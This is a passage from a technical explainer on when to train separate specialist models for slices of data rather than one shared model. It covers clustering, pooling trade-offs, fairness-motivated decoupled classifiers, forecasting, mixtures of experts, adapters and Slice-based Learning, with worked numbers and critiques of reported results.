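The advantage also shrank as the models grew. For the smallest model, the mixture had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 19.2 for a general model trained on equal amounts of data from each domain and given domain labels. For the largest, both scored 13.4, so the eight specialists did no better than the labelled general model, despite having about five times as many parameters in total. The experiment also assumed plenty of data for every domain, and the researchers left rare domains to future work.

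Clustering can divide text that has no source labels. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called cluster-based Branch-Train-Merge. It represents each document by its most distinctive words, groups similar documents, and trains a copy of a pretrained language model on each group. At run time, it combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to those whose groups are closest to the current text.

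The clustering places $D$ documents in $K$ groups of equal size. If $w_d$ represents document $d$, $a_d$ is its group and $h_{a_d}$ is the centre of that group, the method solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{dist}(h_{a_d},w_d)\qquad\text{with } D/K \text{ documents in each group}$$

With the same training budget, splitting the documents into two or more groups always gave lower perplexity than training a single model. In one comparison, a system that used four specialists at a time matched a larger general model with 29% of the training computation. Grouping documents at random did worse than a single model, so the gain came from grouping similar documents and not just from having several models.

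Requiring groups of equal size made little difference with eight groups but helped with 32. But it makes the method a poor fit for rare slices. With 32 groups, each holds about 3% of the documents, so a category that makes up 0.1% of the text could fill only about a thirtieth of its group. Its examples would be as outnumbered there as the water birds on land were in Waterbirds.

The clusters only partly matched human categories. In a collection of academic papers, most political science papers fell into one cluster, while computer science and physics papers were spread over several. On another collection, specialist models trained on clusters did slightly better than those trained on source labels, and both beat a single model. Gururangan, Li and colleagues still saw advantages in human labels, which are simpler, easier to interpret and can capture differences that don't show up in vocabulary.

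*Organize the Web* (2025) developed categories for the topic and format of web pages, which people checked and refined, and compared them with clusters of the same pages. On a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, the clusters scored about 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format, and using 576 clusters instead of 24 barely changed this. Such clustering would probably separate medicine from sport but mix medical textbooks with patients' forum posts, which a model may need to treat very differently.

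Specialists trained on clusters can nevertheless do well on categories named by people. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports a test on five such categories, including code, court opinions and biomedical papers. Each category's documents were scattered over several clusters. Even when the researchers sent a whole category to the specialist for its most common cluster, perplexity was lower than with a single model in all five cases. The comparison included no specialists trained on the named categories, so it doesn't show whether clusters or named categories are the better way to divide the data.

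Human categories can also guide a division that the model learns. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to a mixture of experts, a model in which a router selects or weights several specialists. The researchers created 49 labels by applying the 24 topics from *Organize the Web* separately to English and Chinese text and adding mathematics. Training encouraged the router to use different specialists for different labels. The router's choices did differ more between labels, especially with all 49, but that doesn't by itself make a model more accurate.

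### How expert categories fail

Other experts, like the radiologists who listed subgroups in advance, can miss slices they have never thought of. Cloudflare's release notes, for example, mostly describe weaknesses that someone had already noticed. Unsupervised detection can help by flagging a new kind of bot for its unusual behaviour. But it flags all unusual behaviour, so an expert may still have to interpret the results.

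Experts' categories may also be a poor guide to which inputs are hard for a model, because experts divide a subject by meaning. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of several ways to cluster training examples. Grouping them by how the model's loss on each example changed during training worked much better than grouping them by topic. According to the same survey, the usual human categories are often too broad.

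A category that is a poor way to divide inputs between models can still be useful for testing them. Cloudflare's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* explains that engineers compare each new version of the model with the previous one on narrow segments of traffic before releasing it more widely. Experts also know which failures matter most. A bank might give fraud against elderly customers its own test set, even if the model detects it as well as other fraud, because the victims would find it harder to recover.

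Boundaries also go out of date. In 2021 Cloudflare had to recalibrate its model because a cookie no longer existed, and it warns customers that older versions may become less accurate as traffic changes. In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single control for AI crawlers with three categories: search, agents and training. The new categories reflected what website owners wanted to allow or block, which may have little to do with how hard each type is to detect.

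In bot detection, attackers deliberately change their behaviour. SiliconANGLE reports Cloudflare's view that conventional defences can take weeks or months to update, while attackers' tools change within hours. Experts can reduce this problem by choosing slices with lasting causes. Cloudflare can add a new rule to its whole network in seconds, but changing the boundary of a specialist model takes longer, because the team may have to relabel its data, retrain the model and retest it along with any neighbouring specialists. Where categories change often, it is therefore usually safer to put the experts' knowledge into rules and test sets, which are easier to revise, than into separate models.

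## When a separate model beats a shared one

Even a stable, well-chosen slice may not justify its own model, because the slices where a team most wants a separate model tend to have the fewest examples. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, a slice that makes up 0.2% of the inputs has only 200 for a separate model to learn from. A shared model learns from all 100,000, but most of them may follow a relation that doesn't hold for the slice.

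### The trade-off in a simple regression

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a delivery time, and real answers scatter around their expected values with variance $s^2$ (the noise). Suppose also that the slice's inputs come in $d$ equally common types, and that a separate model fits one number for each type by averaging the answers it has seen. With $n$ examples in the slice, each average uses $n/d$ answers. The variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of answers, so the expected squared error from having limited data, known as the estimation error, is

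$$\frac{s^2}{n/d}=\frac{s^2d}{n}$$

The same formula holds approximately for any linear regression with $d$ fitted parameters, as long as $n$ is much larger than $d$.

Pooling means training one model on the data of all slices together, which brings the estimation error close to zero. However, a pooled model learns the relation that fits the whole dataset best, and its predictions for the slice are typically off by some amount $B$. This is its bias, and more data with the same mix of slices doesn't reduce it. Both models also face the noise itself, which cancels out of the comparison. A separate model therefore does better roughly when

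$$B^2>\frac{s^2d}{n}$$

If $s^2=1$, $d=50$ and the slice has 200 examples, splitting helps only if the squared bias exceeds 0.25, meaning the pooled model's predictions for the slice are off by more than half the standard deviation of the noise. With 5,000 examples, the threshold falls to 0.01, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The formula somewhat underestimates the estimation error for small slices. For normally distributed inputs, the exact error is $s^2d/(n-d-1)$, which is 0.34 for 200 examples.

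A team can lower the threshold by fitting fewer parameters to the slice and taking the rest from the pooled model, as adapters and shared trunks do in neural networks. With 5 parameters instead of 50, the threshold at 200 examples falls from 0.25 to 0.025. But those 5 parameters must be able to express how the slice differs. Suppose the pooled model's squared bias on the slice is 0.1. A full separate model would raise the error from 0.1 to 0.25. A 5-parameter correction that removed four-fifths of the squared bias would lower the error to 0.045, of which 0.02 is remaining squared bias and 0.025 is estimation error.

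Large neural networks often predict well with more weights than training examples, so $d$ is not simply the number of weights in such a network. The formula still shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it can't give an exact threshold.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a similar rule for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, help train models without sharing their data. They measure how much the clients differ by $R^2$, the average squared distance of the clients' ideal parameters from their mean. With $m$ clients and $N$ examples in total, a single shared model has the best achievable worst-case error, up to a constant factor, when $R^2$ is below about $m/N$, and separate models do when it is above. Each client has $n = N/m$ examples, so the threshold again falls in proportion to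 $1/n$.

The proof assumes a bounded, bowl-shaped loss, as in logistic regression, so it does not cover most neural networks. It also assumes that clients have similar amounts of data, although the error guarantees for the two methods hold without this assumption. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn matter in practice.

Nobody knows $B$ or $R$ in advance, so one approach is to train both kinds of model and keep whichever has the lower test error. This is hard with a rare slice because, if it has only 200 examples, a reasonably precise test would use about 140 of them, leaving 60 for training. Cross-validation, which repeats the training with different examples held back each time, makes better use of a small slice but can't remove the uncertainty.

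### Partial pooling

A team can also choose a point between splitting and pooling. Partial pooling shrinks a slice's own estimate towards the overall one, and shrinks it more when the slice has less data. For a simple average, the formula is

$$\hat\theta=w\,\bar y_{\text{slice}}+(1-w)\,\bar y_{\text{all}},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2/n}$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{slice}}$ is the slice's average, $\bar y_{\text{all}}$ is the overall average, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the slices' true averages around the overall one.

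Suppose deliveries in a city take 30 minutes on average, with a noise variance of 100 within each district, and the districts' true averages vary around 30 with a variance of 25. One district has only 4 recorded deliveries, which averaged 42 minutes. Then $s^2/n$ is 100/4 = 25, the weight on the district's own average is one half, and the estimate for the district is 36 minutes. If the 42-minute average came from 36 deliveries, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate 40.8 minutes.

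Over many districts with 4 deliveries each, the expected squared error is 25 whether the company uses each district's own average or the city's. The weighted estimate halves it to 12.5. In the regression example, partial pooling also gives its largest relative gain over the better of splitting and full pooling when the squared bias is close to the threshold where those two do equally well.

Partial pooling improves estimates on average across slices, but it can make the estimate for a very unusual slice worse. If one district is on an island and its deliveries take 60 minutes on average, the weighted estimate from 4 deliveries will be about 45 minutes, while the district's own average would be unbiased. A team worried about one unusual slice may therefore do better with a separate model. Partial pooling also needs several slices to estimate $\tau^2$.

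A method called FedProx applies the same idea to whole models. It gives each client its own parameters $w_i$ but penalises their distance from a shared set:

$$\min\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\left(L_i(w_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_{\text{shared}}-w_i\rVert^2\right)$$

$L_i$ is client $i$'s average loss on its $n_i$ examples. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives separate models, and a very large $\lambda$ forces them all to be the same. For moderate differences between clients, Chen, Zheng and colleagues could only prove a guarantee for FedProx that was weaker than the best achievable one, though they suspect that this is due to a limitation of their proof.

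### Separate classifiers for population groups

Some of the most direct tests come from research on fairness between groups of people. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with 604 people in group A and 600 in group B. The two groups have the same kinds of inputs, but the usual answer for each input in group A is the opposite of the usual answer in group B. Separate classifiers are wrong about a third of the time in each group. A pooled classifier that ignores group membership learns group A's usual answers, because A has four more people, and is wrong for about two-thirds of group B.

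Telling the pooled model which group a person belongs to may not be enough. A linear classifier can add a constant for group B, but it can't reverse the effect of another feature for that group alone. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the cost of coupling. They prove that, in the worst case over all possible datasets, this loss is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. Some models, such as decision trees of unlimited size, have no cost of coupling because they can use a different rule for each group.

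A more flexible shared model can also remove the need to split. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares separate classifiers with a shared one that doesn't use group membership as an input, and judges each approach by its results for the group it serves worse. Splitting helps most when the groups have similar inputs but need different answers. Suppose instead that group A's inputs cluster around −5 and are positive above −5, while group B's cluster around 5 and are positive below 5. A shared rule with a single cut-off gets at least half of one group wrong, but a shared rule that labels everything between −5 and 5 as positive classifies nearly everyone correctly. Images of cyclists at night also look different from most other images, so a large enough network might learn to treat them differently without a separate model.

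Training a separate model for each group can make the worse-served group's results worse when data is limited, though never when it is unlimited. The bounds that Wang and colleagues derive for limited data have an uncertainty of about $\sqrt{D/n_{\min}}$, where $D$ measures the model's complexity and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. These results are for two groups, yes-or-no labels and independent samples. If $D$ is 50 and the smaller group has 200 examples, the uncertainty is 0.5 even before constant factors, which is too large to tell from the bounds whether such a group would gain from a separate model.

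Dwork and colleagues reduce the damage from small samples by training each group's classifier on everyone's data, with a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1 on people outside the group. This is another form of partial pooling. They show that the best choice is to ignore the other groups only when the group's size $n_k$ reaches

$$n_k\ge\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2|C|}{\delta}$$

$|C|$ is the number of classifiers the method chooses from, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $\Delta$ limits how much the gap in error between any two classifiers can change from group to group. With a million classifiers, $\delta=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.1$, a group needs about 3,500 examples to justify a separate model. Suppose it has 200 and the other groups have 10,000 in total. Training on the group's own examples alone guarantees an error within 42 percentage points of the best classifier's, while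 giving the other groups' examples full weight guarantees an error within 16 points. The ideal weight, about 0.4, improves the second guarantee by a fraction of a point. The calculation assumes that training always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error.

Dwork and colleagues ran experiments on 47 public datasets, and the results supported the warning about small samples. Separate linear models trained only on their own group's data did clearly worse on a number of datasets than one model with the group attribute as an input. Separate models that also used the other group's data, with a tuned weight $\theta$, beat the shared model on many datasets and did worse than it much less often than those trained without that data. The experiments used an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute to define the groups, so the results may not carry over to real population groups. In a small test on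 photographs of suits, with 462 of men and only 44 of women, shared and separate classifiers both had an accuracy of 94.5%.

Ustun and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which no group should do worse with its own model than with the pooled model or another group's model. Their procedure starts with one model and splits the population by one attribute at a time, such as sex or age. It then tests the resulting models on held-out data and discards any set that significantly harms a group. The table gives the number of models each method used and then the number of significant harms on new test data.

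| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression, one model per group | Logistic regression, chosen splits | Direct error minimisation, chosen splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 12 | 12 models, 1 harm | 7 models, 1 harm | 9 models, 0 harms |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 6 models, 0 harms | 4 models, 0 harms | 2 models, 0 harms |
| Rearrest | 6 | 6 models, 3 harms | 4 models, 1 harm | 2 models, 0 harms |
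| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 models, 1 harm | 2 models, 1 harm | 4 models, 0 harms |
| Violent reoffending | 6 | 6 models, 0 harms | 2 models, 2 harms | 6 models, 0 harms |

Choosing the splits alone did not reduce the harm, since both versions of logistic regression caused five harms in total. The harms disappeared only when the researchers also trained the classifiers to minimise the number of errors directly, which takes much more computation. With that method, the largest gain for any group ranged from 2.2 points on rearrest to 30.8 points on sleep apnoea, where two models served six groups. Overall error still differed little between methods.

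The test for harm also assumes that a split is safe unless there is evidence of harm. Small groups rarely have enough test data to provide that evidence, so a harmful specialist could easily pass. Ustun and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees their standard, but with a million possible classifiers, six groups, a 5% chance of failure and a 10-point advantage on the training data, each group would need about 91,000 examples. The sleep apnoea dataset has 3,016 in total. Smaller samples may well be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

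All of these methods require each person's group label. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a way to learn the groups and their classifiers together, and reports better accuracy and fairness than methods that used the labels. This approach could help with hidden stratification.

### Global and local forecasting

Forecasters face the same choice when they have many series to predict, such as the weekly sales of every product in a shop. A local method fits a separate model to each series, while a global method fits one model to all of them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a global method can in principle match any set of local forecasts, even if the series are unrelated. This is possible because the model takes each series' history as input and can respond differently to different histories.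 It must give two series with identical histories the same forecast, but so must a local method.

The proof assumes that the model receives the whole history. If it receives only the last few observations, two different series may look the same, so a global model can need a longer memory than local ones. The result also doesn't hold for regression in general. Sales of ice cream and umbrellas depend on temperature in different ways, and a pooled model whose only input is the temperature can't predict both.

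Global methods also have less room to overfit, which means fitting accidents in the training data. Suppose there are $K$ series with $N$ effectively independent observations each. With probability $1-\delta$, the average error on new data exceeds the average training error by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\ln|H_i|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}\;\text{(local)}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\ln|J|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}\;\text{(global)}$$

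A local method chooses from $|H_i|$ functions for series $i$, and a global method chooses from $|J|$ functions for all the series. With 100 series of 50 observations each, 1,000 functions to choose from and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.26 for local methods and 0.03 for a global one, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The global method could therefore use a far more complex model and still have the same guarantee as the local methods.

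These bounds assume independent series, a bounded error and a finite set of functions fixed in advance. They also cover only the average over all series, so a global model could still do badly on a rare one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman find that for any single series, a local method choosing from the same functions has a better worst-case bound than a global one.

In their experiments, a global linear model with 25 parameters beat standard local methods on 617 monthly series covering many subjects. One of those local methods used about 1,600 parameters in total. The result was less clear for M4, a collection of 100,000 series recorded at intervals from an hour to a year. The global models in this test used only the last 12 observations. The table shows the error in forecasting one step ahead, on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores about 1.

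| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best local method | 0.762 |
| One linear model | 0.928 |
| Separate linear models for each recording interval | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| Separate neural networks for each recording interval | 0.763 |
| One neural network with the interval and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

Splitting the series by recording interval clearly helped. But a single network did at least as well once it had the interval and some other features as inputs, so the main problem was probably missing information.

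Splitting the data can help even when the slices are random. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman divided the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups, ten linear models did better than one. The single model was too simple for the data, and splitting added complexity. Random groups did worse than a single model in the language-model experiments of Gururangan, Li and colleagues, so the effect depends on whether the shared model already has enough capacity. A team that sees a gain from specialists should compare them with a random split and with a larger shared model before it attributes the gain to the choice of slices.

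Local methods make up for short histories with built-in knowledge. Forecasters usually specify the length of the seasonal cycle, such as 12 months, while the global linear models learned it from the data. A local linear model that used the previous 40 observations would need at least 80 observations to learn the same pattern, and realistically hundreds or thousands.

### Sample bounds for mixtures of experts

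A mixture of experts trains its specialists and router together. A dense router uses every specialist for every input, while a sparse one runs only a few, which saves computation. Since each input then involves fewer parameters, sparse routing might seem to need less training data as well. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, prove that in the worst case it doesn't. With $K$ specialists of $d_e$ parameters each, a router with $d_g$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the estimation error for both designs is at most of the order of

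$$\frac{Kd_e+d_g}{n}$$

This leaves out logarithmic factors and, for sparse routing, a term for the router's complexity. Different inputs use different specialists, so the system still has to learn all $K$ of them.

For linear specialists, Ghosh and colleagues also prove that every training method has a worst-case error of at least order $Kd_e/n$. In the hardest case, the router sends each group of inputs to a different specialist, so the problem becomes $K$ unrelated regressions with $n/K$ examples each. The formula $s^2d/n$ from the simple regression then gives an error of $s^2Kd_e/n$.

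By the same arithmetic, the average error can be low while the error on a rare slice is high. If specialist $j$ has $n_j$ examples, its error on its own slice is $s^2d_e/n_j$. The slice makes up a share $n_j/n$ of all inputs, so it adds $s^2d_e/n$ to the average error however rare it is. With 8 specialists of 50 parameters each, 10,000 examples in total and $s^2=1$, the average error is 0.04, but a specialist with only 200 of those examples has an error of 0.25 on its slice.

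The upper bounds hold if training finds the parameters with the smallest squared error, the specialists' outputs are bounded, and small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the specialists and in the router's weights. For sparse routing, there must also be a limit on how many ways the router can divide the inputs. Ghosh and colleagues construct a router without this limit that can switch between two specialists arbitrarily often, and no amount of data is enough to learn it.

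Their experiments used synthetic data, four specialists and up to 800,000 training examples. The error from limited data fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ with dense routing and somewhat more slowly with sparse routing. They didn't vary the number of specialists, so they didn't test the claim that more specialists need more data.

### Conditions that favour a specialist

The clearest reason to train a separate model for a slice of inputs is that inputs relate to answers differently in that slice, but this is rarely sufficient. A system that can send the slice to its own model must be able to identify it, so it could instead give a shared model the slice label as an extra input. A separate model has an advantage only if the shared model can't use the label well, because it is too simple or because common examples dominate its training. Adding the label to the shared model is therefore a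 quick test to run before building a separate one.

More data from the slice also favours a specialist. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples cuts the squared bias a shared model must have for the specialist to beat it by a factor of 25. However, the shared model can train on the new examples too. If it is flexible enough to learn the slice's own relation, its bias will shrink, which may remove the specialist's advantage. The case for a separate model is strongest when the new data leave the shared model's bias largely unchanged.

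A built-in rule can take the place of data. Three years of a shop's sales records cover only three Easters, too few for a model to learn how the date moves from year to year. If a rule supplies the date, the model only has to estimate the size and shape of the sales peak. A complete rule, such as a fixed signature for a known type of bot, has no parameters to fit, so it can work even for a category missing from the training data.

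## How specialised models are built

After choosing its slices, a team has to decide how much of the system the slices will share. At one extreme, each slice has its own complete network and needs enough examples to fit every parameter. At the other, all slices share one network and each adds only a small part.

### Mixtures of experts

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described a system that works out its own slices during training. It has several specialists, which papers on the subject call experts, and a router that gives each of them a weight for every input. The system's output is the weighted sum of theirs:

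$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)=1$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for input $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight, which is never negative.

The choice of loss determines whether the experts divide the work. Suppose two experts have equal weights and predict 2 and 1 when the right answer is 3. Their combined output is 1.5. If training reduces the error of the combined output, it raises both predictions by the same amount, and the experts learn to compensate for each other's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the right answer $t$ separately:

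$$\ell=-\log\sum_i g_i\,e^{-\frac12(t-E_i)^2}$$

This loss makes each expert responsible for a share of the example:

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\,e^{-\frac12(t-E_i)^2}}{\sum_j g_j\,e^{-\frac12(t-E_j)^2}}$$

Training then corrects expert $i$ in proportion to $h_i(t-E_i)$ and moves its router weight $g_i$ towards $h_i$. In the example, the expert that predicted 2 has a share of 82%, so it gets the larger correction (0.82 against 0.36) even though its error is smaller. The router will also give it more weight on similar inputs. Over many examples, each expert improves on the inputs it already handles well and receives less training on the rest.

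Early mixtures of this kind tended to send nearby inputs to the same expert, according to *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (Cui, Liu and Chen, 2026). The experts were simple statistical models or shallow networks. Researchers often trained these mixtures by alternating between computing the shares $h_i$ and refitting the experts and router to those shares. Modern systems usually adjust everything together.

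The same feedback can go wrong if one expert gets ahead on all inputs and the others stop learning. Many systems therefore add a penalty for uneven use. Cui and colleagues describe one version, the standard deviation of the experts' average weights divided by their mean. This penalty is 0 if four experts each receive 25% of the weight, and about 1.04 if one receives 70% and the others 10% each.

In a system with eight experts, this penalty pushes each one towards 12.5% of the inputs, which discourages any expert from handling only a rare slice, such as one that makes up 0.2%. Even if the experts divide the inputs neatly, the rare ones may still be mixed in with common ones.

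In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) put eight small experts on top of a shared image network and trained the model to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs. Most experts specialised in one or two classes, while one or two contributed more broadly. Accuracy was about 88.2%, compared with 87.9% for a single output network with the same number of parameters. Every class in this small experiment had 6,000 images, so it didn't test rare classes.

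### Separate networks with a common starting point

Hinton returned to specialists in 2015 with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They had a Google image collection with 15,000 classes and a general model that had taken months to train. They grouped classes that the general model tended to confuse, such as types of mushroom, and trained 61 specialists on about 300 classes each. Every specialist started as a copy of the general model and treated all classes outside its group as one "other" class. Half of its training examples came from its own group and half from the rest of the collection.

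At run time, the general model's best guess determined which specialists to consult. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.1%. The gain is small for 61 extra networks, but each specialist started as a copy of the general model, so it took days to train instead of months. Because the groups come from the general model's own confusions, the method also avoids relying on human categories that don't match the model's difficulties.

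Li, Gururangan and colleagues introduced Branch-Train-Merge, the original form of the cluster-based method described earlier, in 2022. It divides text into domains that people have named and can average the specialists' parameters into a single model. With 64 domains, the collection of specialists performed as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much computation. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* continued this line of work in 2026.

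This approach works even when several organisations hold the data and won't share them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model with one general expert trained on public data and other experts that data owners train separately. Each owner trains its expert alongside a fixed copy of the public one, so that all the experts learn to work with it. The developers then combine the experts into one mixture without training them together. An owner can later withdraw its expert, and the rest of the system keeps working without retraining.

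Adding the experts to the public one improved results by a relative 41% on average. Much of this gain may come from the additional data, since the public expert was not trained on the owners' material. The comparison with an ordinary mixture of experts is more informative, because that mixture could train on all the data with the same amount of computation. *FlexOlmo* reports better results than this mixture and a 10.1% improvement over earlier ways of merging models.

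These methods need a lot of data for each domain. A slice with 200 examples would be too small to train a full copy of a language model, except perhaps with very brief training that left most of the copy unchanged.

### Adapters

An adapter fits a large pretrained model to a slice by adding a small set of weights and leaving the original ones as they were. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted version is

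$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=8$, the original matrix has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Fifty such adapters, one for each of 50 slices, would together be about a fifth of the size of the matrix they modify.

Fewer weights also mean less estimation error, as in the regression example. But the adapter can change the layer's output in only $r$ directions, so it suits slices that need a limited adjustment. It is probably a poor way to store thousands of rare facts.

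An adapter can also protect the other slices. The teddy-bear repair described earlier lowered accuracy on unrelated slices. If the system could recognise which inputs were teddy bears, it could have added $BA$ only for those and left its predictions on all other inputs unchanged. Cui and colleagues mention several methods that automate this choice by treating each adapter as an expert and training a router to select among them.

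### Slice-based Learning

Slice-based Learning shares even more of the model, adding only small components to a single network. Chen, Wu and colleagues start from slicing functions, which are imprecise rules that mark slices in the training data. They describe the added components for a yes-or-no task.

The shared trunk turns an input into a list of numbers, $z$. For each slice $i$, a membership predictor uses $z$ to compute a score $q_i$, which is high if the input probably belongs to the slice. The predictor learns from the slicing function's output, $\lambda_i$ (1 or 0).

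A linear layer also converts $z$ into a slice representation, $r_i$. A prediction head then turns each $r_i$ into a prediction score, $p_i$. When this head is trained, an example counts towards slice $i$ only if the slicing function assigned it to that slice. All slices share the head, so $r_i$ has to capture whatever is different about slice $i$.

The system then combines the slice representations using attention weights:

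$$a=\mathrm{softmax}(q+|p|),\qquad z'=\sum_i a_i r_i$$

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each slice's score is its membership score plus the size of its prediction score, so a slice gets a high weight if the input probably belongs to it, if its prediction is confident, or both. The list includes a base slice, which contains every input. For example, if the membership scores for the base slice, cyclists at night and buses are 2, 1.5 and −3, and the sizes of their prediction scores are 0.5, 2 and 1, the totals are 2.5, 3.5 and −2, which give weights of about 27%, 73% and 0.3%. A final layer, $f$, makes the actual prediction from $z'$.

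Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\ell=\mathrm{CE}(f(z'),y)+\sum_i\mathrm{CE}(q_i,\lambda_i)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{CE}(p_i,y)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. The first part trains the final prediction, the second trains the membership predictors, and the third trains the slice representations. Common examples from outside a slice don't affect that slice's linear layer through the third part, but they still dominate the trunk.

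Adding confidence to the membership score can make results worse if a slice's prediction is confident but wrong. In a test on artificial data with four slices, the full formula had an F1 of 66.7 on one slice, compared with 78.6 for membership scores alone. (F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.) The full formula was better on the other three slices and had a higher overall F1, 82.7 compared with 78.1.

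Chen and colleagues used artificial data with two small slices to compare their method with a full mixture of experts, in which each slice has its own copy of the network. They also tried a shared trunk with a separate output head for each slice.

| Method | Overall F1 | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General network | 96.56 | 52.94 | 68.75 |
| Shared trunk, separate heads | 96.72 | 50.00 | 75.00 |
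| Full mixture of experts | 98.48 | 88.24 | 87.50 |
| Slice-based Learning | 97.92 | 91.18 | 81.25 |

Slice-based Learning did about as well on the slices as the full mixture, with roughly half as many parameters. It beat the general network by an average of 25.4 points over both slices. The paper gives this average as 38.2, but that is the gain on slice 1 alone. It trailed the full mixture by an average of 1.7 points; the reported gap of 6.25 applies only to slice 2.

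Even these differences are weak evidence. Every score in the table matches plain accuracy on a test set of 1,250 points, with 34 in slice 1 and 16 in slice 2. If those were the real sizes, Slice-based Learning got one more point right than the full mixture on slice 1 and one fewer on slice 2.

The next table covers three real tasks. It gives the average score over five runs, with the standard deviation, and then the average gain over the general network on the chosen slices. The first task uses a correlation score and the others use F1.

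| Task | General network | Full mixture | Slice-based Learning | Slice gain, full mixture | Slice gain, Slice-based Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 57.2 ± 0.9 | 58.3 ± 0.7 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 67.0 ± 1.6 | 69.2 ± 1.5 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Is there a cyclist in the frame? | 39.4 ± 5.4 | Out of memory | 40.9 ± 3.9 | n/a | +2.3 |

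Slice-based Learning has the highest overall score on every task, but its leads of 0.5 and 1.5 points over the general network on the first and third tasks could easily be chance. Its 2.5-point lead on the second is about three times the standard error, so it is probably real, but the full mixture did almost as well. The "overall" improvement of up to 4.6 points claimed in the paper's abstract matches the average slice gain on the second task, while the largest overall gain in the table is 2.5 points.

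Good results on the cyclist task may also not carry over to another street, because all the test frames came from a single video clip. The validation frames, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, came from the same clip in alternating batches of five.

The saving in size is clearer. A full mixture adds a whole network for every slice, so ten slices on top of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, would add 1.1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report that their components increased the networks' size by 10–12% in total. Elsewhere the paper gives 5–7% per slice, which doesn't fit that total because each task had about ten slices. Both figures are far below the 100% per slice that a full mixture adds.

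In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested the method on real traffic from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. They applied it to the model that decides which app should handle a request, and defined slices for 20 uncommon types of request, such as buying a book. They scored the model by how often its decisions matched those of the existing production system, so the score did not measure whether users got what they wanted.

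The general model matched more than 99% of decisions overall. On the 20 uncommon types together, Slice-based Learning raised the match rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which the researchers considered significant given the assistant's traffic. It also did better than upsampling, which repeats rare examples during training, on 14 of the 20 types.

This advantage arose partly because upsampling made results worse. Compared with the ordinary general model, Slice-based Learning improved results on eight types, worsened them on five and left seven unchanged. The largest improvement, 1.98 points, was on a type with more than 10,000 examples. Results on the five rarest types, with fewer than 1,000 examples each, did not change. Upsampling worsened results on all five, including one by 21 points, although that could be a loss of only 7 requests out of 33. Wang, Kim and colleagues add that the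 model would become more complex with 200 types, since each type needs its own components.

### Expert layers inside large language models

In large language models, "mixture of experts" usually refers to a design in which some layers of the network contain many small experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Developers do not assign the experts to particular slices of the data. They adopted this design mainly to save computation, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

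The experts might still specialise by subject during training. If they did, a developer could improve a model on a rare subject by retraining only the experts for it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much experts specialise by subject, partly because they measure different things.

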